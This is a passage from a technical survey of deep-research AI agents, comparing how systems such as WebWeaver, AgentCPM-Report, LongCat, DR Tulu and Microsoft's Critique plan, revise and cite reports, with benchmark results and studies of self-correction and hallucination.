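The test of section-by-section writing showed larger differences. It compared a writer given only the evidence for the current section with one that had the whole memory bank in its context at every step. The first writer scored higher on insight (50.02 against 42.72), readability (49.79 against 43.82) and citation accuracy (93.37% against 86.73%). It also produced longer reports, and the experiment did not control for length.

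Alibaba also used WebWeaver to train a smaller model. A stronger model ran the loop on questions from the web, and the team kept about 3,300 planning records and 3,100 writing records from runs that finished and followed the required format. This filter doesn't guarantee that the reports were correct. Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had a citation accuracy of 25% in WebWeaver before training on these records and 85.90% afterwards.

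### AgentCPM-Report starts writing early

WebWeaver's planner finishes before the writer begins. According to *AgentCPM-Report*, this creates an "insight ceiling", because some gaps in the plan appear only when a writer tries to put an argument into words. For example, an agent drafting a section on the cost of leaving the six contracts might discover that the fee depends on the date of notice, which no heading in its plan covers.

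Starting from a thin plan can also let an agent use a smaller model. A detailed outline takes a lot of reasoning and background knowledge, so most research agents depend on large models that run on another company's servers, where the purchasing manager may not be allowed to upload the contracts. AgentCPM-Report uses a model with 8 billion parameters that can run on the company's own machine.

Its loop is as follows:

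1. The agent runs a few broad searches and writes a title and top-level headings, with a brief purpose for each.
2. For each heading, it composes a search query from the request, the purpose of the section and the draft so far. It retrieves material and writes the section.
3. It reads the whole draft and picks the one section that most needs more depth. It adds subheadings there, or ends the run if no section needs them.
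4. It researches and writes the new subsections, then returns to step 3.

The harness allows three levels of heading and at most 12 rounds of deepening.

Throughout the run, the agent can add to the plan but not remove anything from it. It has five actions: start an outline, search, write, expand a section and stop. None of them deletes a section or corrects a sentence. If the first draft gives the freight contract's notice period as 30 days, a later subsection can give it as 90 days, and the report will contain both figures.

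The developers found it hard to teach the model when to stop, because even large models tend to stop at arbitrary points or keep expanding. They forced a large "teacher" model to deepen its reports too far, scored every intermediate draft, and cut each record at the highest-scoring draft. The small model learned from these shortened records to stop at the best draft. It scored 46.73 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 45.80 when trained on the uncut records.

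Two stages of reinforcement learning followed. The first rewarded separate skills, such as retrieving relevant documents and stopping at a suitable time, and raised the score to 48.81. The second rewarded the quality of the whole report and raised the score to 50.11, slightly above the 49.71 of Google's agent. The model scored higher than Google's agent on insight (52.64 against 49.45) but lower on readability (44.17 against 50.00).

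These gains call for some caution because the small model was trained and tested with much the same kind of grading. The team graded the training reports with weighted checklists, which a model had written by the same method that DeepResearch Bench uses.

The ablation most relevant to the "insight ceiling" uses a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, with no special training. It compares writing a report from a fixed, detailed outline, prepared after searching, with alternating between drafting and deepening. The alternating method scored 50.72, against 49.90 for the fixed outline, and gained 1.19 points on insight. That is a small difference for something described as a ceiling. WebWeaver finishes planning at a very different time from AgentCPM-Report, but with the same Qwen model, benchmark and judge it scored 50.62, a tenth of a point below the alternating method. The two systems also differ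 in their sources, since WebWeaver searched the live web and AgentCPM-Report searches a local store.

Another experiment forced the trained agent to deepen its report a fixed number of times, from 0 to 15. Scores rose until about nine rounds and then levelled off. Comprehensiveness and insight each gained nearly 6 points between shallow and sufficiently deep reports. When the fully trained agent could choose when to stop, it deepened its report 8.6 times on average. So extra rounds help on broad research questions, and AI-Q 2.1's default of two is well short of nine, although each of its rounds does more work than one of this agent's.

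### LongCat agrees a specification and edits locally

Zhu and colleagues see three dangers in letting a single growing draft guide the research. Evidence, notes and draft text must all fit in the same limited context. Early findings influence later searches and narrow the range of views. And each full rewrite regenerates passages that the new evidence does not affect, which can damage text that was already right. They therefore do most of the early revision on a specification, which is much shorter than the report, and limit later rewriting to individual sections.

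1. Three planners search separately, and each proposes a specification. It lists the sections and gives each one a scope, research questions, cases to cover and possible sources.
2. A judge model merges the three proposals. A critic looks for missing questions and cases, and a reviser adds them.
3. A program checks that every section has a unique number and all the required fields. After this the specification no longer changes.
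4. Researchers work in parallel. Each receives the request, the full specification and one section to research and write.
5. A program joins the sections in order and leaves any overlaps in place.
6. A global editor reads the whole draft and identifies repetition and conflicts. It decides which section should hold each piece of material and writes instructions.
7. Local editors follow these instructions. Each rewrites its own section using facts and citations already in the draft.

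In one recorded run, on portfolio management, two researchers both described a 1992 finding by the economists Fama and French that undermined a standard theory of share prices. The global editor assigned the full account to one section and told a local editor to keep a brief mention in the other. The edited passage kept the finding and pointed readers to "S1.5" for details, but they could not have found S1.5 because the heading in the finished report had no such number.

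Writing sections in parallel also makes some tasks harder. A section that ranks the six contracts by risk needs the dates from all the other sections, but LongCat's researchers do not see each other's work. The researcher on the ranking would have to look up every date again, and could give a different deadline from the researcher on the freight contract. ADORE has a similar risk because it divides its evidence. LongCat's global editor might notice the conflict, but it could not run a search to settle it. WebWeaver's writer can more easily avoid such conflicts because it writes the sections in order and can read the earlier ones.

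Meituan compared LongCat with the research agents of three large American companies. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Benchmark | LongCat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 |

LongCat's lead of 0.30 points on DeepResearch Bench is too small to mean much, and two systems on the public leaderboard of September 2026 scored higher. Its leads on the other two benchmarks are larger. LongCat was weaker on readability in DeepResearch Bench and on citation quality in ResearchRubrics, where Claude's agent scored 67.27 and LongCat 65.00. On Meituan's own benchmark, LongCat scored 76.04, second to ChatGPT's 76.59.

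LongCat's design relies heavily on the specification, so Zhu and colleagues tested how much work should go into it. On a subset of ResearchRubrics, they saved the plan at four stages and produced a full report from each version. They also measured how many of the rubric's points each plan already covered.

| Plan used | Points covered by the plan | Report score | Score on implicit requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
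| One planner | 53.76% | 81.67 | 82.21 |
| Three planners, merged | 60.47% | 85.13 | 87.11 |
| Merged, then one round of criticism | 63.14% | 84.34 | 82.76 |
| Merged, then two rounds | 62.48% | 84.89 | 87.99 |

Merging three plans improved both the plan and the report. The first round of criticism then made the plan cover more of the rubric, but the report's overall score fell slightly. Its score on explicit requirements rose by 2.5 points, while its score on implicit requirements fell by more than 4 and recovered in the second round. Each report received only one grade, so changes of this size may partly be chance. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a plan covering more of the rubric will lead to a better report.

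One good criticism can achieve little. In the case of a report on generative AI and the labour market, the critic noticed that the plan omitted a study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The reviser added the study, a researcher found it, and the final text included its result, that programmers with the assistant finished a task 55.8% faster. The report still scored 11.43 out of 100. It was more than 121,000 characters long and left out studies that the rubric required, including one that compared doctors' and a chatbot's answers to patients. Neither the critic nor any planner had listed those studies, and the loop does not revise the specification once section research begins.

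The team also tested the system with parts removed, on subsets of DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. The full system averaged 63.91. The average fell to 59.56 when a single planner and a reviser handled planning without a judge or critic, to 62.07 when one researcher covered the whole report, and to 63.30 without the editors. The planning stage therefore contributed the most, and editing contributed very little.

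More editing helped on one of the two benchmarks. An improved editor, which could also read excerpts from the sources, went over the drafts three times. Scores rose by 2.51 points on DeepResearch Bench II and by 0.09 on ResearchRubrics. In one report, the editor corrected a table that listed 3,348 participants across the Arab region for a study of 280 students and 50 staff in Jordan. In another, on universal basic income, it made the structure clearer but weakened the attribution of the figures, and the score fell. The judge's scoring was also somewhat inconsistent. In a report on hydroforming, a way of shaping metal, it credited an edited version mostly for facts that the unedited draft already contained.

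### Treating the draft as noise

Google's test-time diffusion researcher takes rewriting further than the other systems. Han and colleagues borrowed the idea from image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture appears. In the research agent, the rough first draft corresponds to the noisy picture, and its gaps and outdated claims correspond to the noise. Each round of searching and rewriting should remove some of them. "Test-time" means that the rewriting happens while the agent works on a request, with no further training of the model.

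Revising a draft is only partly like removing noise from an image. An image model is trained on pictures to which its developers have added noise, so it has many examples of what to remove. A false sentence in a report can look exactly like a true one, and the agent will correct it only if a search happens to turn up contrary evidence.

Unlike AgentCPM-Report, Google's method keeps every sentence open to correction until the last round. But a search about the price of packaging also leads the model to rewrite the paragraphs on freight, which is the risk that Meituan's design tries to avoid. Li and colleagues class Google's agent with systems that search from a fixed outline, and object that new findings can therefore change the text but not the structure. None of the three teams reports a score for Google's method beside its own.

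### Training the loop into the model

A developer can also keep the harness simple and train the model to search well by itself. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released an example on 1 December 2026 called DR Tulu 2, a model with 4 billion parameters. Chen, Faria and colleagues describe in *DR Tulu 2* how they trained it from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B using only reinforcement learning, with no reports from a stronger model to imitate.

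This training requires questions, a way to grade the answers and something to search. The live web is slow and expensive for the purpose. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, one attempt at a question often takes more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate about 10 million. The team therefore built simulated search environments, in four steps:

1. They start with a collection of documents and a small set of seeds, such as names, facts or user queries. About 100 seeds are enough.
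2. From each seed, a research agent explores the collection. It uses what it finds to write a question and a verifier, which is a set of criteria for grading answers.
3. Software simulates the searches that another agent would probably make for that question, and fetches the resulting web pages once.
4. The model practises on a local search engine that holds these pages, and earns a reward when its answer satisfies the verifier.

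In the team's comparison, search fees fell from $4,548 on the live web to $17.52, and the average search wait per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. These savings made longer training attempts practical. The model could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt, compared with as few as 10 for some earlier open agents.

A model trained on a fixed set of pages might do badly on the real web, so Chen and colleagues tested all versions on the live web. The untrained model answered 27.5% of questions correctly, the model trained on the live web 35.4%, and the model trained in simulation 38.2%. To their surprise, training with a weaker search engine produced a better agent than training with a stronger one, because the model learned to search more persistently.

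DR Tulu 2 averaged 49.3 over ten benchmarks of web, financial and scientific research, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. A general Qwen model nearly 100 times larger scored only 0.9 points higher than DR Tulu 2. These averages measure accuracy in answering questions, so they show that a small model can learn to find information, but not that it can organise or revise a report as long as those LongCat writes.

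Ai2's first DR Tulu, a model with 8 billion parameters, is closer to report writing. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* explains that most open agents had been trained on short questions with easily checked answers. To train the model on long answers, the team used rubrics that changed during training to include newly found information and reflect differences between the model's own attempts.

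A company could in principle build a simulated environment from its own contracts, but it would have to check the verifiers first. If the agent that writes the questions overlooks Schedule 4, its verifier will reward the wrong answer, "30 days", and training will reinforce it.

### How much comes from the loop

Leaderboards compare complete products, which differ in both loop and model. The experiments below hold one of the two constant.

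| Change | Held constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat's loop instead of one agent that searches and then writes | LongCat-2.0 | Average of three benchmarks: 47.04 → 58.05 |
| Drafting and deepening instead of a fixed outline | Qwen3-235B | DeepResearch Bench: 49.90 → 50.72 |
| Evidence for one section instead of the whole memory bank | Claude Sonnet 4 | Insight: 42.72 → 50.02 |
| Current LongCat model instead of LongCat-2.0 | LongCat's loop | Average of three benchmarks: 58.05 → 62.14 |
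| Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Qwen3-30B | WebWeaver's loop | DeepResearch Bench: 46.77 → 50.58; citation accuracy: 25.00% → 93.37% |
| Trained instead of untrained Qwen3-8B | Ai2's search pipeline | DeepResearch Bench: 18.2 → 45.4 |

Meituan's figures are the most useful because they show the effects of the loop and the newer model on the same benchmarks. The loop added 11.0 points and the newer model added 4.1. The loop helped most on DeepResearch Bench II, where the score rose from 33.13 to 48.68. This is plausible because the benchmark requires many separate facts, and parallel researchers can collect more of them. The newer model helped most on ResearchRubrics, where the score rose from 71.90 to 79.83.

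Some of those 11 points may come from the full loop doing more searching and writing, which a buyer would have to pay for on every report. The single agent had to write its report in one response of at most 65,536 tokens, while the full loop spread planning, research and editing over many calls. Zhu and colleagues limited the total work but did not make it equal in the two arms.

The much smaller gain in AgentCPM-Report's experiment is consistent with this. Both arms of the experiment retrieved evidence and wrote from an outline, and they differed only in the timing of the plan. Replacing one long search with an organised division of the work seems to matter considerably more than exactly when planning ends.

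Citation accuracy depends heavily on the model. WebWeaver gave Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4 the same procedure for retrieving evidence, but three quarters of the smaller Qwen model's citations failed the check. Training that model on finished runs restored most of the accuracy without changing the loop. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*, the page for its earlier model, likewise reports that training the model to imitate worked examples raised its score from 18.2 to 39.0, and that reinforcement learning then raised it to 45.4.

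The last stage of AgentCPM-Report's training also supports this. It raised the score by 1.3 points while the average number of deepening rounds fell only slightly, from 8.9 to 8.6, so the model was making better use of about the same number of rounds.

Meituan did not run its current model as a single agent that searches and then writes, so its figures don't show whether a stronger model still gains 11 points from the loop or can already do some of the loop's work by itself.

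## A test of whether agents improve their own reports when told to reflect

LongCat's scores hardly changed when Meituan removed its editors, but that experiment tested only one design, in which the editors could not search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested revision more directly in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. In their test, MR DRE (Multi-turn Revision of Deep Research Agent Evaluation), they asked five agents to revise their own finished reports and scored both versions against the same rubric.

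### The agents, the questions and the requests

Two of the five agents are commercial: OpenAI's, which ran on the cheaper of the company's two research models, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The third, Open Deep Research, has public code and comes from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The team ran it mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The last two, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research and the first version of Ai2's DR Tulu, are open models trained for research. All five agents used models from 2025. The team left Tongyi out of the citation scores because its training did not include citations.

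The questions came from three sets with rubrics by experts: the whole of ResearchRubrics, 100 questions from a general set called Dr. Bench, and 65 on AI research from ResearcherBench. A rubric had between 13 and 26 points on average. After its first report, each agent received one of three requests:

- **Content.** The test picks a rubric point that the report misses, and a language model rewrites it as a user's comment. One comment asked for an explanation of how small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones.
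- **Format.** The test starts from 21 stock requests, such as adding a glossary or a short summary at the top, and adapts one to the report. A good revision changes the layout and keeps the content.
- **Reflection.** The whole message is "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the simulated comments and found nearly all of them natural and specific enough to act on. Real users are often vaguer or contradict themselves, so the simulated comments were probably easier to act on than most real ones.

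### Five measures of a revision

An LLM judge gives each rubric point a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1, for absent, partial or full coverage. Each point also has a weight *w*.

coverage = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The bottom line leaves out points with negative weights, which describe faults.

A model checks the citations by splitting the report into single claims and comparing each claim with the pages it cites. *E* is the set of all claims, *E*cited is the set of claims with at least one citation, and *S* is the set of claims that a cited page supports.

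citation faithfulness = |*S*| / |*E*cited|

claim groundedness = |*S*| / |*E*|

The first reports from OpenAI's agent contained 64 claims on average. About 29 had a citation, and the cited pages supported about 21 of those. The agent's faithfulness was therefore around 70% and its groundedness around a third. An agent could raise its faithfulness by citing only its safest claims, but its groundedness would then fall.

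The last two measures compare the old report with the new one:

incorporation rate = requested points that now have full coverage / requested points

break rate = points that scored above 0 before and score lower now / points that scored above 0 before

For format requests, a judge simply decides whether the agent followed the instruction.

Suppose a rubric for the six contracts has six points of equal weight, and the purchasing manager asks the agent to add the missing packaging price.

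| Rubric point | First report | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Freight: deadline for notice | 1 | 0.5 |
| Packaging: price on renewal | 0 | 1 |
| Refrigeration: cost of leaving | 1 | 1 |
| Web hosting: length of renewal | 1 | 1 |
| Payroll: notice period | 0.5 | 0 |
| Laboratory tests: limit on liability | 1 | 1 |

The agent added the packaging price, so its incorporation rate is 100%. Coverage is 75% (4.5/6) both before and after the revision. But two of the five points that the first report covered got worse, so the break rate is 40% (2/5). A manager who checked only the packaging section would miss the damage to the freight deadline.

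The break rate is unweighted. If the freight deadline counted three times as much as each of the other points, coverage would fall from 81% to 69%, but the break rate would still be 40%. The break rate is also not adjusted for chance. An agent that writes a whole new report will lose some points simply because the second text is different, and a judge may score the same sentence differently a second time. To check the judge, two of the researchers read both versions of each report for 30 points that it had marked as broken. They agreed with about 96% of its scores.

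### What the revisions did

The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, except that Perplexity's agent followed 85.5% of the format requests. But they also damaged material they hadn't been asked to change. Break rates, averaged over the three kinds of request, ranged from 16% for DR Tulu to 28% for Perplexity.

The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the three question sets.

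| Agent | Coverage after content request | Coverage after format request | Coverage after reflection | Citation faithfulness after reflection | Break rate after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −5.9 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −6.6 | 14.9% |
| Perplexity | −10.1 | −14.5 | −5.9 | −61.3 | 20.5% |
| LangChain | −8.5 | −6.4 | +3.6 | −5.5 | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | −5.0 | −7.4 | −0.3 | – | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 | −4.1 | 11.4% |

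Content requests gave the most surprising results. The agents nearly always added the missing content that the comment identified, but coverage still fell for four of the five. The break rate for these requests averaged 31%, so a typical revision gained one point and lost several others.

Bare reflection harmed the reports less, but it rarely improved them. Coverage clearly fell for OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents, while the changes for Tongyi and DR Tulu were too small to distinguish from chance. Only LangChain's agent covered more of the rubric, largely by adding text that a reader could not verify from its citations. After reflection, its reports had about 11 more claims on average, but the number of claims supported by a cited page rose by less than two.

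Citation faithfulness fell for all four agents that cite sources. Perplexity's score fell by 56 to 67 points, depending on the question set, because 68% of its reports had no citations after reflection, not because it had begun to invent references. The claims in those reports may have been as true as before, but readers could no longer check them.

In one published failure, the user asked the agent only to vary the sentence lengths in a report on the data company Palantir. The agent rewrote the company's history in a livelier style and dropped a whole paragraph. The original mentioned that Palantir went public through a direct listing, but the new version mentioned only an "IPO", which is a different way of going public.

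A stronger model may break less of what its report already covers. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's more expensive research model on ten questions, at an estimated $5 to $8 per report. Under bare reflection, it broke 4.6% of what it had covered and its coverage rose by half a point, but its citation faithfulness fell by 21.7 points. When given a content request, it still broke 19.1%. Ten questions are too few to show how much the better model helps.

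### Four rounds and two attempted remedies

The team also kept making content requests, for up to four versions of each report, on 75 questions where every agent's first report had missed at least four points. They compared each agent with an ideal one that makes every requested change and breaks nothing. By the fourth version, the agents trailed this ideal by between 9 points (OpenAI) and 26 points (Perplexity). OpenAI's, LangChain's and Ai2's agents gradually improved their coverage, and their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%. Perplexity's and Tongyi's agents made little progress or got worse.

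Agents also undid their own corrections. After its first revision, Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90% of the requests. By the fourth version, only 66% of all the requests so far were satisfied, even though the earlier comments were still in the agent's context. A manager who sends several rounds of comments therefore has to recheck the earlier ones each time. Sending the comments together works better, because coverage rose and break rates fell when one message asked for several missing points.

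Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction to change nothing else. The second gave the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, which could run up to ten web searches. The results for content requests were:

| Agent | Remedy | Coverage | Break rate | Citation faithfulness |
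|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | None | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that such fixes fall short. This is true of citations, which became less reliable with the separate reviser. But that reviser also made the reports more complete, cutting the break rate for coverage by nearly two thirds and turning a loss of coverage into a gain for OpenAI's agent. Neither remedy helped much with format requests, where break rates stayed between 12% and 17%.

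### A later test with better feedback

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, repeated the reflection test with different questions and a newer model. They ran three models inside LangChain's agent on 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark based on real users' research requests. Each agent revised its report once after being told only to reflect and, in a separate arm, revised the same report twice with guidance.

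| Model | Bare reflection | First guided revision | Second guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +2.42 | +15.35 | +1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.09 | +11.42 | −4.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.54 | +8.15 | +4.01 |

The combination of GPT-4.1-mini and LangChain's agent, which Chen and colleagues had also used, improved a little with reflection in both tests. The two stronger models did not improve. With reflection, DeepSeek's reports met 199 rubric points they had previously missed, but missed 198 they had previously met. All three models did more research than the first time, but they did not focus the extra research on the weak parts of their reports.

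For the guided revisions, another model looked at which rubric points the report had met and missed, and worked out what was wrong with the research. It then suggested two or three themes to investigate, under instructions not to repeat the rubric. On a task about detecting deepfakes, it advised the agent to read the laws themselves instead of policy summaries. The agent found the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and its compliance date, and its score rose from 50 to 79.

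Good advice did not always help. For an analysis of the exchange operator CME Group, the feedback recommended using quarterly filings. The agent could not find the operating cash flow for one quarter, so every calculation that depended on it failed. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from its table. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

The model that gave the feedback had seen how the judge marked the report against the rubric. The gains from guidance therefore show that agents can make good use of accurate feedback, but not that a critic could give such feedback from the report alone.

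Sabharwal and colleagues also measured how much old text survived the second guided revision. GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its cited addresses and 2% of its five-word sequences, and it lost 24% of the rubric points it had met. DeepSeek kept 54% of the addresses and 27% of the sequences, and lost 9% of the points. GPT-4.1-mini fell between the two on all three measures. Three models are too few to prove that rewriting causes the losses, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that starts again has to rediscover what it got right. LongCat's local edits avoid this risk for sections that need no change.

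The second guided revision mostly helped weak reports. With GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had averaged 44.7 beforehand, and the rest had averaged 66.2. Some of this difference is probably chance, since a report that scored high by luck tends to score lower next time. But a fairly good report also has less room to improve and more to lose from a rewrite.

### Finding an error is harder than fixing it

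*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of early work on self-correction, describes that work as relying on the idea that a model can recognise an error more easily than it can avoid one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having a model answer questions with known answers, review its answers, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

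The answer key helped because it kept the model from revising correct answers. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Reflexion's question-answering tests had relied on such a key.

Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of the Self-Refine experiments, where the model had to write text containing a list of required concepts. The requirements were clearer in the feedback prompt than in the original request. With the clearer wording in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it. If a reflection step helps because its prompt mentions amendments and side letters, for instance, it may be better to mention them in the plan.

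*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Correcting an error is often easy. Any current model can rewrite the freight paragraph once someone points out that Schedule 4 changes the notice period. Detecting the error is the hard part, as Zhou (2026) also argues in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, drawing on earlier research.

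A model also tends to miss errors in its own output that it would notice in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Most models readily correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 = 3, but many let the same statement stand when it appears as their own. Tsui measures this as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

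A model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct their own errors but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. The 14 models were not reasoning models, whose training data contain many more corrections.

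This suggests that a harness could easily get better criticism by presenting the draft to the critic as somebody else's work, though the gain may be small. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known the right answer for most of the rest.

A critic that knows only what the writer knows will have the same gaps in its knowledge. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this problem circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback given in words, and note that no internal critique can supply information the model lacks. Wrong tool results cause a similar problem, because a model that has accepted a false but well-formed result will rarely contradict it on reflection (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Reflex*).

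Stronger models will not necessarily benefit more from reflection. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger one. The paper suggests that strong models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors that remain are harder to correct. The comparison included GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it fits the DRACO results, where only the weakest model gained from reflection.

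### When a second look does help

The case for self-correction is stronger when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a range of tasks without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. A second attempt removed about 66% of the errors on average. It made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of all cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning problem, the gain was larger where answers were easier to verify.

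By contrast, in a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing or compare self-correction with making several fresh attempts with the same effort. In the older tests by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%.

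Some parts of a report can be checked much as the logical formula can. A model can check whether all six contracts have a renewal date, whether the dates in the ranking match those in the sections, and whether the agent has opened every schedule that a clause mentions. It has no comparable test for whether the analysis is deep enough. A reflection prompt that lists the checks the model can make gives it much more guidance than a request to "reflect".

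The form of the checklist matters too. Zhou required an 8-billion-parameter model to put each criticism into one of five error categories, and accuracy on difficult questions fell from 50% to 38%. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed the error to the formatting of its answer, and it often gave the same diagnosis on every later attempt. The drop was only marginally significant, and a larger model might do better.

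Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, compared a fixed workflow with reflective agents at extracting details of datasets from up to 50 research papers. They used a small model and ran each system once. Reflection by a language model changed the process substantially but improved the output only modestly.

Training agents to reflect may help more than prompting them to. Dong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recoveries from failed tool calls and on corrections from simulated users, and it outperformed other reflection methods on tool-use tasks. Software could check whether the agent had completed those tasks, but it can seldom do so for a report.

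### A second model as reviewer

If the writer and the critic share blind spots, an obvious response is to use a different model for the critic. Microsoft does this in Researcher, the report-writing agent in its office software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a feature called Critique. One model plans, searches and writes a draft. A second model reviews the sources, the completeness of the report and the evidence for its main claims, then produces an improved version. In the setup described on Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it.

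Microsoft tested Critique on all 100 DRACO tasks, running each five times. Critique scored higher than Researcher using a single model, by 3.33 points on breadth and depth, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved, unlike in the MR DRE test of a separate reviser. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, all except academic questions and searches for a single obscure fact.

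These modest figures are the best published here for a reviewer that works without an answer key. Microsoft also reports a lead of 7.0 points, or 13.88%, over Perplexity's agent, which implies a total score of about 57 with Critique and probably about 54 without it. In the test by Sabharwal and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started from a similar score and gained 8 points from feedback based on the rubric. The systems differ, and that test used only half the tasks, but the comparison suggests that a reviewer without the rubric finds well under half of what a reviewer with it can find.

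It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from having a second model. Microsoft compared Critique with a single-model Researcher, but not with one in which GPT spends equally long reviewing its own draft. A second pass by the same model might have produced part of the improvement. Tayal and colleagues find that discussion among several models helps only when the models are genuinely different, because models that share biases tend to agree on the same mistakes.

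Microsoft offers another option, Council, which avoids the dangers of rewriting. A model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. If one report lists the notice period for the freight contract as 30 days and the other lists it as 90, the manager knows what to look up. But if both reports miss Schedule 4, the summary will show them agreeing on the wrong date.

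The material a reviewer can read matters, as does the choice of model. According to Microsoft's post, Critique improves citations mainly by making better use of sources the first model already found. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a setup for scientific studies that gives the reviewer more to examine. A critic first comments on the research agent's five best ideas without seeing how the agent ranked them, so the ranking cannot influence its opinion. Later, a reviewer receives the draft and the records behind it, reruns the study, searches for earlier work and writes numbered findings. The research agent then has two hours to respond and submit a final version. For the six contracts, a similar reviewer would need the contract files as well as the draft, so that it could open Schedule 4 itself.

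## A test of where false claims enter a report and how they spread

A reviewer cannot tell from a finished report how a false sentence got there. The agent may have misread a page early in the run and repeated the mistake in every later note, or made the sentence up while writing the last paragraph. To find where such errors begin, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked each run's trajectory, the full record of what the agent planned, searched, read and wrote. Their test, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions ("hallucination" is researchers' term for content that a model makes up). They gave it to commercial agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba and xAI, and to a Salesforce agent whose code is public.

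### Dividing a run into pieces

The commercial agents do not provide a structured log, so the team rebuilt each run from the web page the user sees. They arranged each run in rounds of planning, searching and summarising, with the report as the last summary. A language model then divided the text into three kinds of unit. A sub-query is one condition in the user's request, an action is one step the agent says it will take, and a claim is one factual statement in the notes or the report.

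Each unit has to make sense by itself, and the model must not split a sentence in a way that changes its meaning. "The packaging and payroll contracts renew in March" becomes two units. "The freight contract requires 30 days' notice unless Schedule 4 provides otherwise" stays whole, because removing the condition would change its meaning. The model drops opinions and statements hedged with words such as "may" or "likely", so a wrong guess does not count against an agent that presents it as a guess.

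An automatic checker compares each claim in the report with the documents it cites, and each claim in the notes with everything the agent has retrieved. It picks the five most relevant 15-sentence chunks. A small model accepts the clearest cases, and a larger one, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides the rest. If a cited document does not support a claim, the checker searches the other retrieved documents. If nothing retrieved supports a claim in the notes, it checks whether the claim follows from earlier claims that passed, so a reasonable inference does not count as an error.

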